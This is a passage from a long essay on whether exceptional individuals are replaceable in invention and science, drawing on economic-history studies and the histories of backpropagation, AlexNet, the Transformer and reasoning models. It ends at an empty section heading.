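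This pattern could also arise if growing industries attracted or trained mechanics. To address this, Kelly and colleagues used an "instrument", a variable that should be related to textile employment only through skill. Theirs was the fee that families paid to apprentice a son to a watchmaker between 1750 and 1780, which should have been lower where many masters competed for apprentices. When they used only the differences in skill that the fee predicted, the estimated effect of skill rose by about half. It also became much less precise, with a 95% interval from roughly a third of the new estimate to 1.7 times it.

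They also checked trades whose technology had hardly changed, such as shoemaking and woodworking. As expected, the supply of mechanics did not predict where these trades were located. But it did not predict the location of heavy metalworking either, once they controlled for coal and long-established metal districts. The statistical evidence that mechanical skill mattered therefore comes mostly from textiles.

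*The Last Crusade*, an essay on the published article, questions whether the instrument solves the problem, because the number of watchmakers in a county may have depended on earlier economic growth. The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argue that Atlantic trade, including the slave trade and cotton, created the demand for skilled workers. If so, trade could have increased both the number of watchmakers and textile growth. The essay also objects that comparing English counties can't explain why industrialisation began in Britain and not in France.

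Both objections are reasonable. The study makes a good case that skilled labour helped decide where in England the textile industry settled, but a much weaker case that skilled labour explains Britain's lead. It also can't measure how much the great inventors contributed. Manufacturers in every county could in principle use the same inventions, such as Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, so comparing counties can show who was able to use an invention, but not how much later it would have come without its inventor.

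### An educated elite in France

British mechanics learned mostly on the job, and Mokyr (2021) calls apprenticeship the main source of technical skill in this period. Average schooling seems to have mattered much less. The county study found no clear relationship between literacy and textile employment.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, found something similar in France when they compared the effects of average education and an educated elite. They measured the elite by subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, an Enlightenment reference work that described science and manufacturing methods in detail. Cities with more subscribers per person grew faster after industrialisation began. Places with higher literacy were richer at a given time but did not grow faster.

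The working paper by Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) covers 193 cities and uses a publisher's list of 7,081 French subscriptions to one edition. More than half of the cities had no subscribers. Among the rest, subscriptions ranged from 0.5 per 1,000 inhabitants in Strasbourg to 16.3 in Valence, which is still only about one for every 61 people.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer also looked at a survey of about 14,000 French firms from 1839 to 1847. Firms in innovative industries were more productive in areas with more subscribers, while firms in older industries were not. This suggests that the elite helped by adopting new technology and running it well. General prosperity is a less likely explanation, because it would probably have helped both kinds of firm.

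Subscribers were often wealthy, but the evidence suggests that their knowledge mattered, not just their money. Cities with many noble families grew faster only if they also had many subscribers, and total book sales did not predict growth. Squicciarini and Voigtländer do not claim that reading the *Encyclopédie* caused growth. Places with scientific societies before 1750 tended to have more subscribers later, so the subscriptions probably indicate where educated people interested in science had long lived. Some other difference between cities could still explain both the presence of these people and the growth.

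The English study measured skilled mechanics, who might never have read the *Encyclopédie*, while the French study measured its subscribers, including nobles who may have had no mechanical skill. In both countries, the group that predicted growth was a small part of the population but still included thousands of people. Most of the mechanics were probably ordinary by the standards of their trades, and their routine skill was unusual only compared with that of the whole workforce.

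### Collective invention in Cornwall

A technology can also improve a great deal after its famous inventor stops contributing. The economist Robert Allen calls it "collective invention" when rival firms share technical information and each makes small improvements to a common design. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how this happened with the steam engines that pumped water out of copper and tin mines in Cornwall.

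Cornwall had no coal of its own, so mine owners cared a lot about fuel. They measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot with a bushel of coal.

| Engine | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|
| Older design, as improved by John Smeaton, 1772 | 9.5 |
| Watt's first pumping engines | 18 |
| Watt's established design | 26 |
| Average Cornish engine, 1821 | 28 |
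| Average Cornish engine, early 1840s | over 50 |
| Best Cornish engines, early 1840s | over 100 |

Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a third of what the owners saved on fuel. Their patent was very broad, and they refused to license it to Cornish engineers who wanted to improve the engine. One was Jonathan Hornblower, who had developed his own engine by 1781. The patent expired in 1800, but for about a decade afterward the mine owners enjoyed lower costs and neglected their engines.

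In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report, which became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, on the design and performance of each engine. Efficiency then began to rise steadily. The engineer William Pole wrote in 1844 that the improvements since 1821 had been so gradual that it was difficult to say who had made them. The improvements included higher steam pressure, larger boilers and better insulation. The average engine's duty, or efficiency, rose by about 3 log percent a year over this period. That is slow compared with modern technologies, but it nearly doubled efficiency.

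Engineers had good reasons to share their results. Nobody had an adequate theory of steam engines, so engineers learned mostly by comparing existing ones. Mines hired them for one engine at a time, so a published record of good performance helped their careers. Investors often owned shares in several mines and gained when engines improved across the district. Of the 873 British steam-engine patents between 1750 and 1852, only 14 went to Cornish engineers, and only six of those came after the *Reporter* began.

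The case is less clear evidence against the importance of individuals. Richard Trevithick built his first high-pressure engine of the Cornish type at about the time the *Reporter* started. He did not patent it and let others copy it, and his design became the standard. We can't tell how much of the later progress came from the *Reporter* and how much from the potential of Trevithick's design. The idle decade after 1800 suggests that the end of Watt's patent was not enough by itself to produce progress.

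Watt's established design had less than three times the duty of Smeaton's engine, and the best Cornish engines eventually had almost four times the duty of Watt's. By this measure, more of the improvement came after Watt than from him. Meisenzahl and Mokyr cite a similar finding from John Enos's study of petroleum refining, where most productivity growth came from improving new processes after their introduction.

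### The Ortega hypothesis

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset similarly wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of "astoundingly mediocre" men. He thought that specialisation and reliable methods allowed people of modest ability to produce useful results almost mechanically. Sociologists later used the term "Ortega hypothesis" for the idea that great advances rest on many minor contributions.

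The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested it in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) by looking at whose work physicists cited. If the hypothesis were true, important papers should cite many little-known scientists. The Coles found that a relatively small number of physicists had produced most of the work that others built on. Even minor papers disproportionately cited eminent scientists. The Coles suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists.

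Lutz Bornmann, Félix de Moya Anegón and Loet Leydesdorff (2010) ran a much larger test in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* They examined papers published in 2003 in the life, health, physical and social sciences, and the earlier papers these cited. In every field, highly cited papers cited other highly cited papers more often than medium-impact papers did. Bornmann and colleagues concluded that this supported Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants and counted against Ortega.

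One problem with this test is that some topics attract far more researchers than others. A paper on a popular topic has more potential readers to cite it, and so do the earlier papers it builds on. Highly cited papers would then tend to cite other highly cited papers even if the work on popular topics was no better. Scientists also give famous colleagues more credit for similar work, as Merton found.

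A more basic objection is that a paper's citations miss its indirect dependence on other work. An important paper may cite a famous scientist whose own work relied on measurements by dozens of little-known ones. Suppose every paper has 20 references, 12 to leading scientists and eight to ordinary ones. The 20 papers cited by the important paper then have 400 references between them, 160 of them to ordinary scientists. The important paper therefore depends on many more ordinary contributions than the eight it cites. But their share is still 40%, so tracing citations further back would not necessarily overturn the Coles' result.

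A bigger problem is that scientists rarely cite some kinds of contribution, such as the technician who got an instrument to work, the failed experiment that saved them a year, or a result so familiar that it is in textbooks. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, who criticised the Coles' test in *Testing the Ortega Hypothesis* (1987), had earlier compared a small sample of papers with the work that had evidently influenced them, and found that the papers cited only about 30% of it.

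The Coles and Ortega could also both be partly right, because a contribution can be necessary without its author being hard to replace. If a theory depends on a thousand measurements, and any of 10,000 scientists could make each one, losing one of those scientists would hardly matter, but losing most of them would delay the theory badly. Citation counts can't show whether science could manage with fewer scientists. A government that wanted to employ only the leading scientists would also have to identify them before they had done their best work.

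### When leading scientists die or lose their posts

Unexpected deaths are closer to an experiment, because they remove scientists for reasons unrelated to their research. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. After the deaths, these co-authors published 5 to 8% less, adjusted for quality, than similar researchers whose eminent co-authors had lived, and the decline lasted. For a star with 50 co-authors, the lost output equals that of two and a half to four people, in addition to the star's own.

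The decline was greater among co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's, while working in the same place as the star made less difference. This suggests that they lost a source of ideas, not just a helpful colleague nearby.

Some of the effect may come from helpfulness rather than brilliance. In *Reconceptualizing Stars* (2012), Alexander Oettl used the acknowledgements in immunology papers to identify scientists who often helped their colleagues. The quality of co-authors' work fell when one of these scientists died, but co-authors' output did not change after the death of a highly productive scientist who had not been especially helpful.

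Losing an ordinary collaborator can also reduce people's output for years. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), by Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, examined American inventors who died early, most of whom were not stars. Eight years later, their co-inventors had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they would otherwise have had. People who work together for years develop shared knowledge and habits that they can't easily rebuild with somebody else. So a fall in collaborators' output doesn't by itself show that the person who died was exceptional.

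The effect of a star scientist's death on the whole field is more relevant to whether science needed the star. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. The star's collaborators published fewer papers in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. Within about five years, this increase had offset the collaborators' decline.

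Many of the newcomers came from other fields and drew on different earlier research. Their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had enough control over journals or funding to block rivals, so deliberate obstruction is probably not the main explanation. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. In the model of delay, losing such a leader increases the number of groups working on the problem.

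The study covers scientists who were already eminent, so most had probably done their most important work before they died. It therefore measures what a field lost when a famous career was cut short, and doesn't show that the stars were useless or that science would have been better off without them. A field may also recover quickly because its star had already made the main discovery, leaving others to develop it.

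Another natural experiment began in 1933, when the Nazi government started dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome academics. About 15% of German university researchers lost their posts. Since the government did not choose them for the quality of their work, the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare departments that lost many scientists with those that lost few or none.

Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) found that professor quality had large effects on doctoral students in mathematics. A fall of one standard deviation in a department's professor quality reduced a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points.

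But in *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no effect on the dismissed scientists' colleagues in the same department. Physicists, chemists and mathematicians published about as much as before, even after losing very distinguished colleagues. This need not contradict the study of co-authors, because people in the same department often work on different problems.

The dismissals still badly damaged departments as a whole. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared their effect with that of the Allied bombing of university buildings during the Second World War. Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times the effect of losing 10% of its buildings. The effect of the bombing eventually disappeared, but the dismissals reduced output for decades. Losing star scientists was especially harmful, apparently because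 they had helped attract other good researchers.

But much of what Germany lost went to other countries. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States. The loss to German universities therefore overstates the loss to science as a whole.

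### Talent that never reached research

The studies of deaths and dismissals involve people who had already become scientists. *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), by Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, instead follows the careers of 4,711 talented teenagers who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends a small team to this annual contest, and each contestant can score up to 42 points.

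Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. If these differences compound, an extra ten points corresponds to about 29% more publications and 55% more citations. All the contestants were among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so differences in ability seem to matter even at the top. A gold medallist was about 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments.

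Talent alone was not enough, though. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Many of the contestants from low-income countries probably never had a realistic chance of a research career.

Agarwal and Gaule's data do not establish that the ability of the most talented contestants is "irreplaceable", as they describe it. If a gold medallist becomes a banker, the study records the papers that person did not write, but not whether someone else proved the same theorems. The wasted talent can even support the opposite view. If many people with the ability to make major discoveries never become researchers, the famous discoverers were not the only people who could have made them, but the ones who also had the opportunity.

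*Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science* (2023), a follow-up by Agarwal, Ina Ganguli, Gaule and Geoff Smith, suggests that surroundings matter a great deal. Medallists who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries, even after the researchers controlled for their scores as teenagers. Some of this gap may exist because American universities chose the applicants who were already doing best.

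### The growth of teams

Most researchers now work in groups, which makes individual contributions harder to identify. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi analysed 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years.

Team papers also received more citations than papers by one author, 1.7 times as many in 1955 and 2.1 times as many by 2000. They had also become 6.3 times as likely to receive at least 1,000 citations, so the most influential work came increasingly from teams. Some of the gap may exist because several authors have more colleagues to tell about a paper and more occasions to cite it themselves.

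Exceptional people could matter as much as ever even as teams grow, because a team might succeed mainly thanks to its best member. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones tested this in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019), using 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They estimated each person's typical citation impact from all their solo and team work, then checked how well the impact of a team's members predicted the impact of its work.

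The best predictor was close to the harmonic mean, a type of average that gives more weight to low numbers. For two people with scores of 20 and 5, the ordinary average is 12.5, but the harmonic mean is 8. Doubling the weaker partner's score raises the harmonic mean to 13.3, while doubling the stronger partner's score raises it only to 8.9. A brilliant researcher apparently can't make up for a weak colleague, at least in work that needs both of them. Watt had a similar difficulty with his smiths.

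Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that people tend to work with others of similar impact. Their result suggests that exceptional people do their best work with other very good researchers, so a laboratory may gain more from a consistently strong group than from one star. It does not mean that exceptional people are unimportant.

### Replaceable to whom?

These studies differ in what they compare, and so in what they can show about whether anyone was replaceable.

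| Evidence | Comparison | What it can show about replaceability |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies of British craftsmen | None, since all were successful | Inventors needed skilled help, but not how hard either was to replace |
| English counties and French cities | Places with more or fewer skilled people | Whether a place needed a skilled group, not whether it needed any one member |
| Cornish engines | One district before and after engineers shared results | Progress could continue without Watt, but perhaps not without Trevithick |
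| Citations | Famous and little-known authors | Whose work others used, not who else could have done it |
| Early deaths | Stars who died and similar stars who lived | The loss to collaborators and to a field from the rest of a famous career |
| Dismissals in Germany | Departments that lost more or fewer scientists | The loss to a department, not to the world |
| Mathematics contestants | People with different scores or home countries | How far ability and opportunity predict output, not what others would have discovered |
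| Team and solo papers | Work by groups and by individuals | How common and influential teamwork is, not who was essential to it |

A scientist who is nearly impossible for a department to replace can be fairly easy for the field to replace. German departments suffered for decades after the dismissals, while fields that lost a star scientist had made up for the collaborators' lower output within about five years. Fields recover more easily because they only need someone to take up the problem, whereas a department has to persuade someone equally good to join it.

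None of these designs measures a great discoverer's full counterfactual contribution. That would require knowing what happens when a future Einstein dies at 20, before anyone has heard of him. The Olympiad data come closest, because they cover people whose talent was recognized before their careers began. But they show only how much those people went on to publish, not which discoveries were delayed or never made because some of them did something else.

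## Who and what advanced AI

AI's history is short and well documented, so for its main advances one can ask who else was close, what tools and data the work needed, and how soon others matched it. Backpropagation, the image-recognition network AlexNet, the Transformer and reasoning models are four of the most important. In each case, other people had already reached the result or were working on something very similar. The hard part was often recognising that an existing idea had become worth trying.

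### Backpropagation

Training a network requires knowing how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The obvious way to find out is to change one parameter at a time, rerunning the network and measuring the error after each change. NETtalk, a 1986 network that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 parameters, so each round of adjustments would have taken 18,630 runs, one for each parameter plus the original run.

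Backpropagation calculates how each parameter affects the error, using one pass forward through the network and one pass backward. It relies on the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies effects along a path. Suppose a small increase in a parameter raises a neuron's signal by twice as much, and a small increase in that signal lowers the error by three times as much. A small increase in the parameter then lowers the error by six times as much. The calculation starts at the output and works backward, using each layer's results to calculate those of the layer before it.

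Several people found this method. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces its essence to work from around 1960 on optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system such as a rocket. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who is a party to many of the field's disputes over credit, attributes the first publication of the general method to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) adds that Paul Werbos did not propose using it to train neural networks until 1982. Linnainmaa had been studying rounding errors, and he wrote his master's thesis in Finnish. Hardly anyone cited the thesis before the 2010s, according to the online history *backstory of backpropagation*.

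Werbos had worked out the method at Harvard in about 1971. By his account, his thesis committee first doubted that it would work and later called it too trivial for a doctorate. He eventually used it in a model for forecasting nationalism, which earned him the degree in 1974. The psychologist David Rumelhart found the method independently in 1982. Schmidhuber's *Who invented backpropagation?* also lists related work from 1985 by Parker and by LeCun. In 1986, Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made the method popular. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) reports that Hinton, in an interview published in 2018, confirmed that many others had invented backpropagation before the 1986 paper.

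The invention therefore did not depend on the 1986 team. The team contributed more to the method's acceptance, by showing that a network's inner layers could learn useful features by themselves. Without the paper, the work of Werbos, Parker and LeCun might have had the same effect within a few years. Computing also became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, by Schmidhuber's estimate, so a demonstration was much easier in 1986 than it had been for Linnainmaa.

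Many able people missed or rejected backpropagation. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff spent years in the early 1960s trying to train networks with two layers. Their artificial neurons switched abruptly between off and on, so a small change in a parameter usually had no effect, and backpropagation works only when such changes have measurable effects. Widrow said later that they would have "given our eye teeth" for such a method. When Werbos proposed smoother neurons to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, Minsky replied that everybody knew real neurons were all-or-nothing. Adding more researchers who shared this belief would not have helped much.

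Hinton was also slow to accept backpropagation. When Rumelhart described it to him in 1982, Hinton explained why he thought it would not work, then spent more than a year on a rival method called the Boltzmann machine. He finally asked his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation, and when nobody agreed, he wrote the program himself in a weekend.

### AlexNet

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image. Once it has learned to detect an edge in one corner, it can therefore detect edges anywhere. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. AlexNet was wrong on 16.4% of the images and the runner-up on 26.2%, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).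 The previous year's winner was wrong on 25.8%.

AlexNet depended on other people's work. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced the basic convolutional design in 1979. Nvidia released software in 2007 that let programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation. The training images came from a project that Fei-Fei Li started in 2006, against conventional wisdom, to collect pictures for every noun in English. Li paid large numbers of online workers to label the images (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, and a full training run took five to six days.

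The closest competitor was DanNet, a convolutional network that Dan Cireşan and others built in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland. It also ran on graphics chips, and it won four contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012. In one, it recognised traffic signs better than people did. Hsu notes that these contests used smaller datasets and did not change the direction of computer vision research. The Swiss group does not appear among the ImageNet entrants of those years, but it had most of what it needed. Without the Toronto team, somebody would probably have won ImageNet with a similar network within a year or two.

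Others caught up quickly once they had seen AlexNet. In 2013, when most entries used deep convolutional networks, nine teams beat its error rate of 16.4%. Andrew Howard, a consultant competing alone, reached 13.6%. Oxford's team went from 27.0% to 15.2% in a year, and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. These groups already knew a great deal about computer vision but had lacked a reason to change methods.

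By Hinton's own account, Sutskever thought that they should do it, Krizhevsky "made it work", and Hinton "got the Nobel Prize". Li may have been harder to replace than any of them. Two groups were training convolutional networks on graphics chips, but few people were willing to spend years labelling millions of photographs for a contest that did not yet exist. Like Cyrus Field with his cable, she organised a project that others doubted and persisted with it.

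### The Transformer

The attention calculation in a Transformer gives each pair of tokens a relevance score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. If "it" scores 2 against "cat" and 0 against "mat", the standard conversion gives weights of 88% and 12%, so the new representation of "it" is mostly information from "cat".

Attention was several years old when the Transformer appeared. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a translation network that still read text one word at a time. In 2016 a Google team used attention without sequential reading to compare pairs of sentences. In May 2017 researchers at Facebook published a translation system that combined attention with convolutions. A month later, *Attention Is All You Need*, by eight researchers at Google, introduced the Transformer. They had removed everything that forced the network to read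 in sequence, so graphics chips could process all the words of a training text at once.

On a standard English-to-German translation test, the Transformer scored 28.4, while a combination of several Facebook models scored 26.4 and took about three times as much compute to train. Facebook was working on the same problem at the same time and for the same reason, but it used convolutions and could have kept improving them for years without trying attention alone.

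Schmidhuber describes networks he published in 1991 as Transformers with "linearized self-attention", apart from a normalisation step. If he is right, the Transformer's central operation did not depend on the Google team. But a widely used version didn't appear until 26 years later, so having the operation early evidently was not enough for wide use.

Nobody knows how long rivals would have needed to find the Transformer themselves, because Google published it. OpenAI used the design in its first GPT model a year later. Given the earlier work, a delay of a few years seems more likely than a decade. Even that could have held AI back, since this design accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. It is also difficult to pick out one essential person, because the paper's eight authors said they had contributed equally and listed themselves in random order.

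### Reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as one in mathematics, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. With enough practice, a model learns to work at length, notice mistakes and try another approach.

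OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The company published graphs showing that o1 improved with more training and with more time to think, but it kept the details of the method secret. Some of the ideas were already public. Researchers at Google had shown in 2022 that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps, and a team from Stanford and Google had trained a model on those of its own solutions that led to correct answers.

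Two Chinese companies announced models comparable to o1 on 20 January 2025, about four months after its preview and less than seven weeks after its full version. DeepSeek reported that its R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for o1. Moonshot reported 77.5% for Kimi k1.5. DeepSeek also described an experimental version, R1-Zero, that received no worked solutions to imitate. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score on the same contest from 15.6% to 71.0%.

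OpenAI's announcement helped the two companies considerably by showing that the approach worked. But DeepSeek was already working in this direction. In February 2024, seven months before the preview of o1, it had published the reinforcement learning method that it later used for R1 and had applied it to mathematics. Reasoning models are therefore the case in which the first inventors look easiest to replace. Without OpenAI, reasoning models might have arrived several months to a year later.

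### Computing power and the ideas to use it

These histories fit the view that AI advanced mainly because computing power grew. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1998 that AI had progressed slowly because its computers were far too weak. He wrote that individual researchers' programs had run at about one million instructions per second for three decades, while matching the human brain would take roughly 100 trillion. He reached that figure by estimating the computing needed to do what the retina does and scaling it up to the size of the brain. On this view, old ideas would start to work once computers were fast enough.

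Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods able to use more computation eventually overtake programs built on human knowledge. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly tried to build in such knowledge, which helped at first. Sutton thought that researchers kept forgetting the lesson because they liked to believe that their own insight was what mattered.

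All the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer ran on one machine with eight graphics chips, and Nvidia sold a machine with eight chips of that type for $129,000. Schmidhuber estimates that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years. At that rate, the same computing power would have cost about $20 billion in 1991, when he published his precursor to the Transformer, so even the most brilliant researcher could not have tested the idea at that scale.

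But people still had to develop the methods that faster computers ran, including search and learning, the two Sutton favoured. The essay *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes the computing-only interpretation of *The Bitter Lesson* as largely a misreading. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 over seven years, while Moore's law would have cut the cost by a factor of only 11.

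That comparison accounts for falling chip prices but not for larger budgets. Better algorithms did more than cheaper hardware to make AlexNet's level of performance affordable, but the leading systems also benefited from more total compute. At a doubling every six months, the compute used to train notable AI systems rose roughly 16,000-fold in seven years.

Progress can depend on ideas that do not take a genius to find, as an example in the same essay shows. One widely used translation program checked every possible pair of French and English words against every sentence in its collection. Changing the order of the loops, so that the program considered only words that occurred together, cut the work from about 90 trillion steps to 10 million. A competent programmer can find such an improvement, although the program's many users apparently had not.

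### A statistical estimate

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to measure how much computing and people each contribute. They used a standard economic formula:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where Y is the output of AI research, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A covers everything else. Doubling the computing power alone raises output by 15%. Doubling the number of researchers alone raises it by 74%.

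Even so, Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that Moore's law was the main driver of progress, because computing grew so quickly. A stock of computing that doubles every two years grows by 35 log percent a year. Multiplying that by 0.2 gives 7 log percent, or a doubling every ten years, which is how fast AI papers and patents grew. The match is only approximate, because a growing workforce should also have increased output. If the number of researchers had grown by 3% a year, for example, output would have doubled about every seven years.

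Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents of 0.2 and 0.8 from the American research and development industry, where about 80% of the value produced goes to employees, rather than from data on AI progress. They reason that if markets are competitive, each input's share of income reflects its contribution. This method prevented them from adjusting the exponents to fit their results, and the formula tracks several measures of output reasonably well over five decades. But the exponents might be very different for an AI laboratory. If a laboratory spent two thirds of its research budget on computing, the same reasoning would give computing an exponent of 0.67.

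The formula also underestimates recent progress. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 combinations of AI tasks and datasets doubled every two and a half to three years. Their calculation assumes that AI's share of all computing stayed constant, but they suspect that it rose. Nvidia's revenue grew from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

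The main limitation for the question of genius is that L measures only the number of researchers. The formula counts a Nobel laureate and a new graduate as the same amount of labour, and a constant absorbs any difference in skill. Douglas and Verstyuk infer from the exponent of 0.8 that the field needs more "highly skilled researchers", but their data support only the claim that it benefits from more researchers.

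### How much compute an innovation needed

Barnett (2025) tested whether good ideas in AI required huge computers, in which case only a few people at rich companies could have had them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute the original researchers used to develop each one.

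| Innovation | What it does | Operations used in the original research |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Lets tokens draw directly on one another | 4 × 10^19 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Keeps signals in the network at a stable size | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | Divides a model's parameters, and the values used to update them, among many chips | Negligible, but on very large hardware |
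| FlashAttention, 2022 | Calculates attention with less movement of data | 6.2 × 10^20 |

About half of the 36 advances would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half would have been possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which are common in current data centres. The Transformer, the biggest algorithmic advance in language models, used eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Many university departments could have afforded this, so a lack of hardware does not explain why they missed it.

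These estimates leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successful ones. They also leave out the earlier research that each innovation built on and the larger tests that later confirmed it. Barnett covered only pretraining innovations that companies had made public. Counting innovations also gives a trivial refinement the same weight as the Transformer.

Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, fewer people may have enough hardware to make the next discovery, and their access to it could make them harder to replace. Barnett notes, however, that researchers without that hardware would probably find ways to test their ideas with less compute.

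### The case for exceptional people

Some researchers were right about neural networks when most of their colleagues were not. AI researchers had largely rejected the approach by the early 1970s. Interest revived in the 1980s and then fell again, as rival methods did better on standard tests such as reading handwritten digits. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 and kept working on neural networks. LeCun worked with him there, and Krizhevsky and Sutskever were later Hinton's students. Without researchers like them, there might have been nobody ready to use graphics chips and ImageNet.

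Researchers outside Hinton's group also persisted. In Ukraine, Alexey Ivakhnenko had trained an eight-layer network by 1971. Schmidhuber and his student Sepp Hochreiter published the LSTM in 1997, and another of Schmidhuber's students, Alex Graves, used it to win handwriting recognition contests in 2009. Schmidhuber has an interest in stressing this work, but there is no doubt that it was done.

A small research community can be essential even if each group in it is replaceable. Suppose, using the earlier model of delay, that only five equally able groups pursue an unpopular approach, and each has a 10% chance per year of making the breakthrough. Losing one group would delay the expected breakthrough by six months, while losing four would delay it by eight years.

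Persistence can also look wiser in hindsight because people who hold on to an unpopular idea that turns out to be wrong are mostly forgotten. Hinton was as loyal to Boltzmann machines as he was to neural networks in general. In 1995 he still found Boltzmann machines more satisfying than backpropagation, which turned out to be far more useful. Telling insight from luck would require counting everyone who persisted with an unpopular idea, including those who failed.

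A second argument is that the same people worked on several major advances. Hinton worked on the 1986 backpropagation paper, AlexNet and an influential 2015 paper on distillation. Sutskever worked on AlexNet, an important translation network from 2014, the Go program AlphaGo and the first GPT. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the Transformer paper with seven others, led a 2017 paper on mixture of experts and introduced an activation function that many current language models use.

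Chance is a more plausible explanation for this if few people had a realistic opportunity to contribute. Suppose ten breakthroughs each had eight contributors, drawn at random. In a pool of 10,000 researchers, it is very unlikely that anyone would contribute to three or more, but in a pool of 100, about four people would. Hinton taught Sutskever, and all three worked at Google, which had more computers than almost any university. They are probably unusually good at this work, but their repeated success does not show how many others could have done the same in their position.

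### What the pay of star researchers shows

In 2025 companies began offering AI researchers sums that few chief executives earn. The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, 24, about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch a package that could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta disputed that description. Companies risking their own money evidently thought a few people were worth far more than the next best candidates.

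High pay can also reflect how much money a researcher's decisions affect. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If one person's judgement makes 1% of that spending twice as productive, the gain is worth $500 million. With a budget that large, a researcher need only be slightly better than the available alternative to justify high pay. The same researcher at a university might produce equally good ideas but be worth a thousandth as much to an employer.

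Employers may also be paying for what a researcher knows about a rival. Somebody who leaves a leading laboratory knows which experiments worked and, often more usefully, which expensive ones failed. A developer's private methods can save so much compute that knowing only some of them could justify an enormous salary, even if the recruit invented none of them. The field gains much less from such a hire, because the knowledge already existed.

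This explanation fits some offers better than others. Tulloch had worked at OpenAI and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with other former OpenAI staff. Deitke came from a non-profit research institute and a small start-up, so Meta was probably paying mostly for his ability. We can't tell from either offer how much later any advance would have come without these researchers. A salary reflects a person's worth to one company competing with others, and the field might lose very little if that person went to a rival.

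### Catching up and copying

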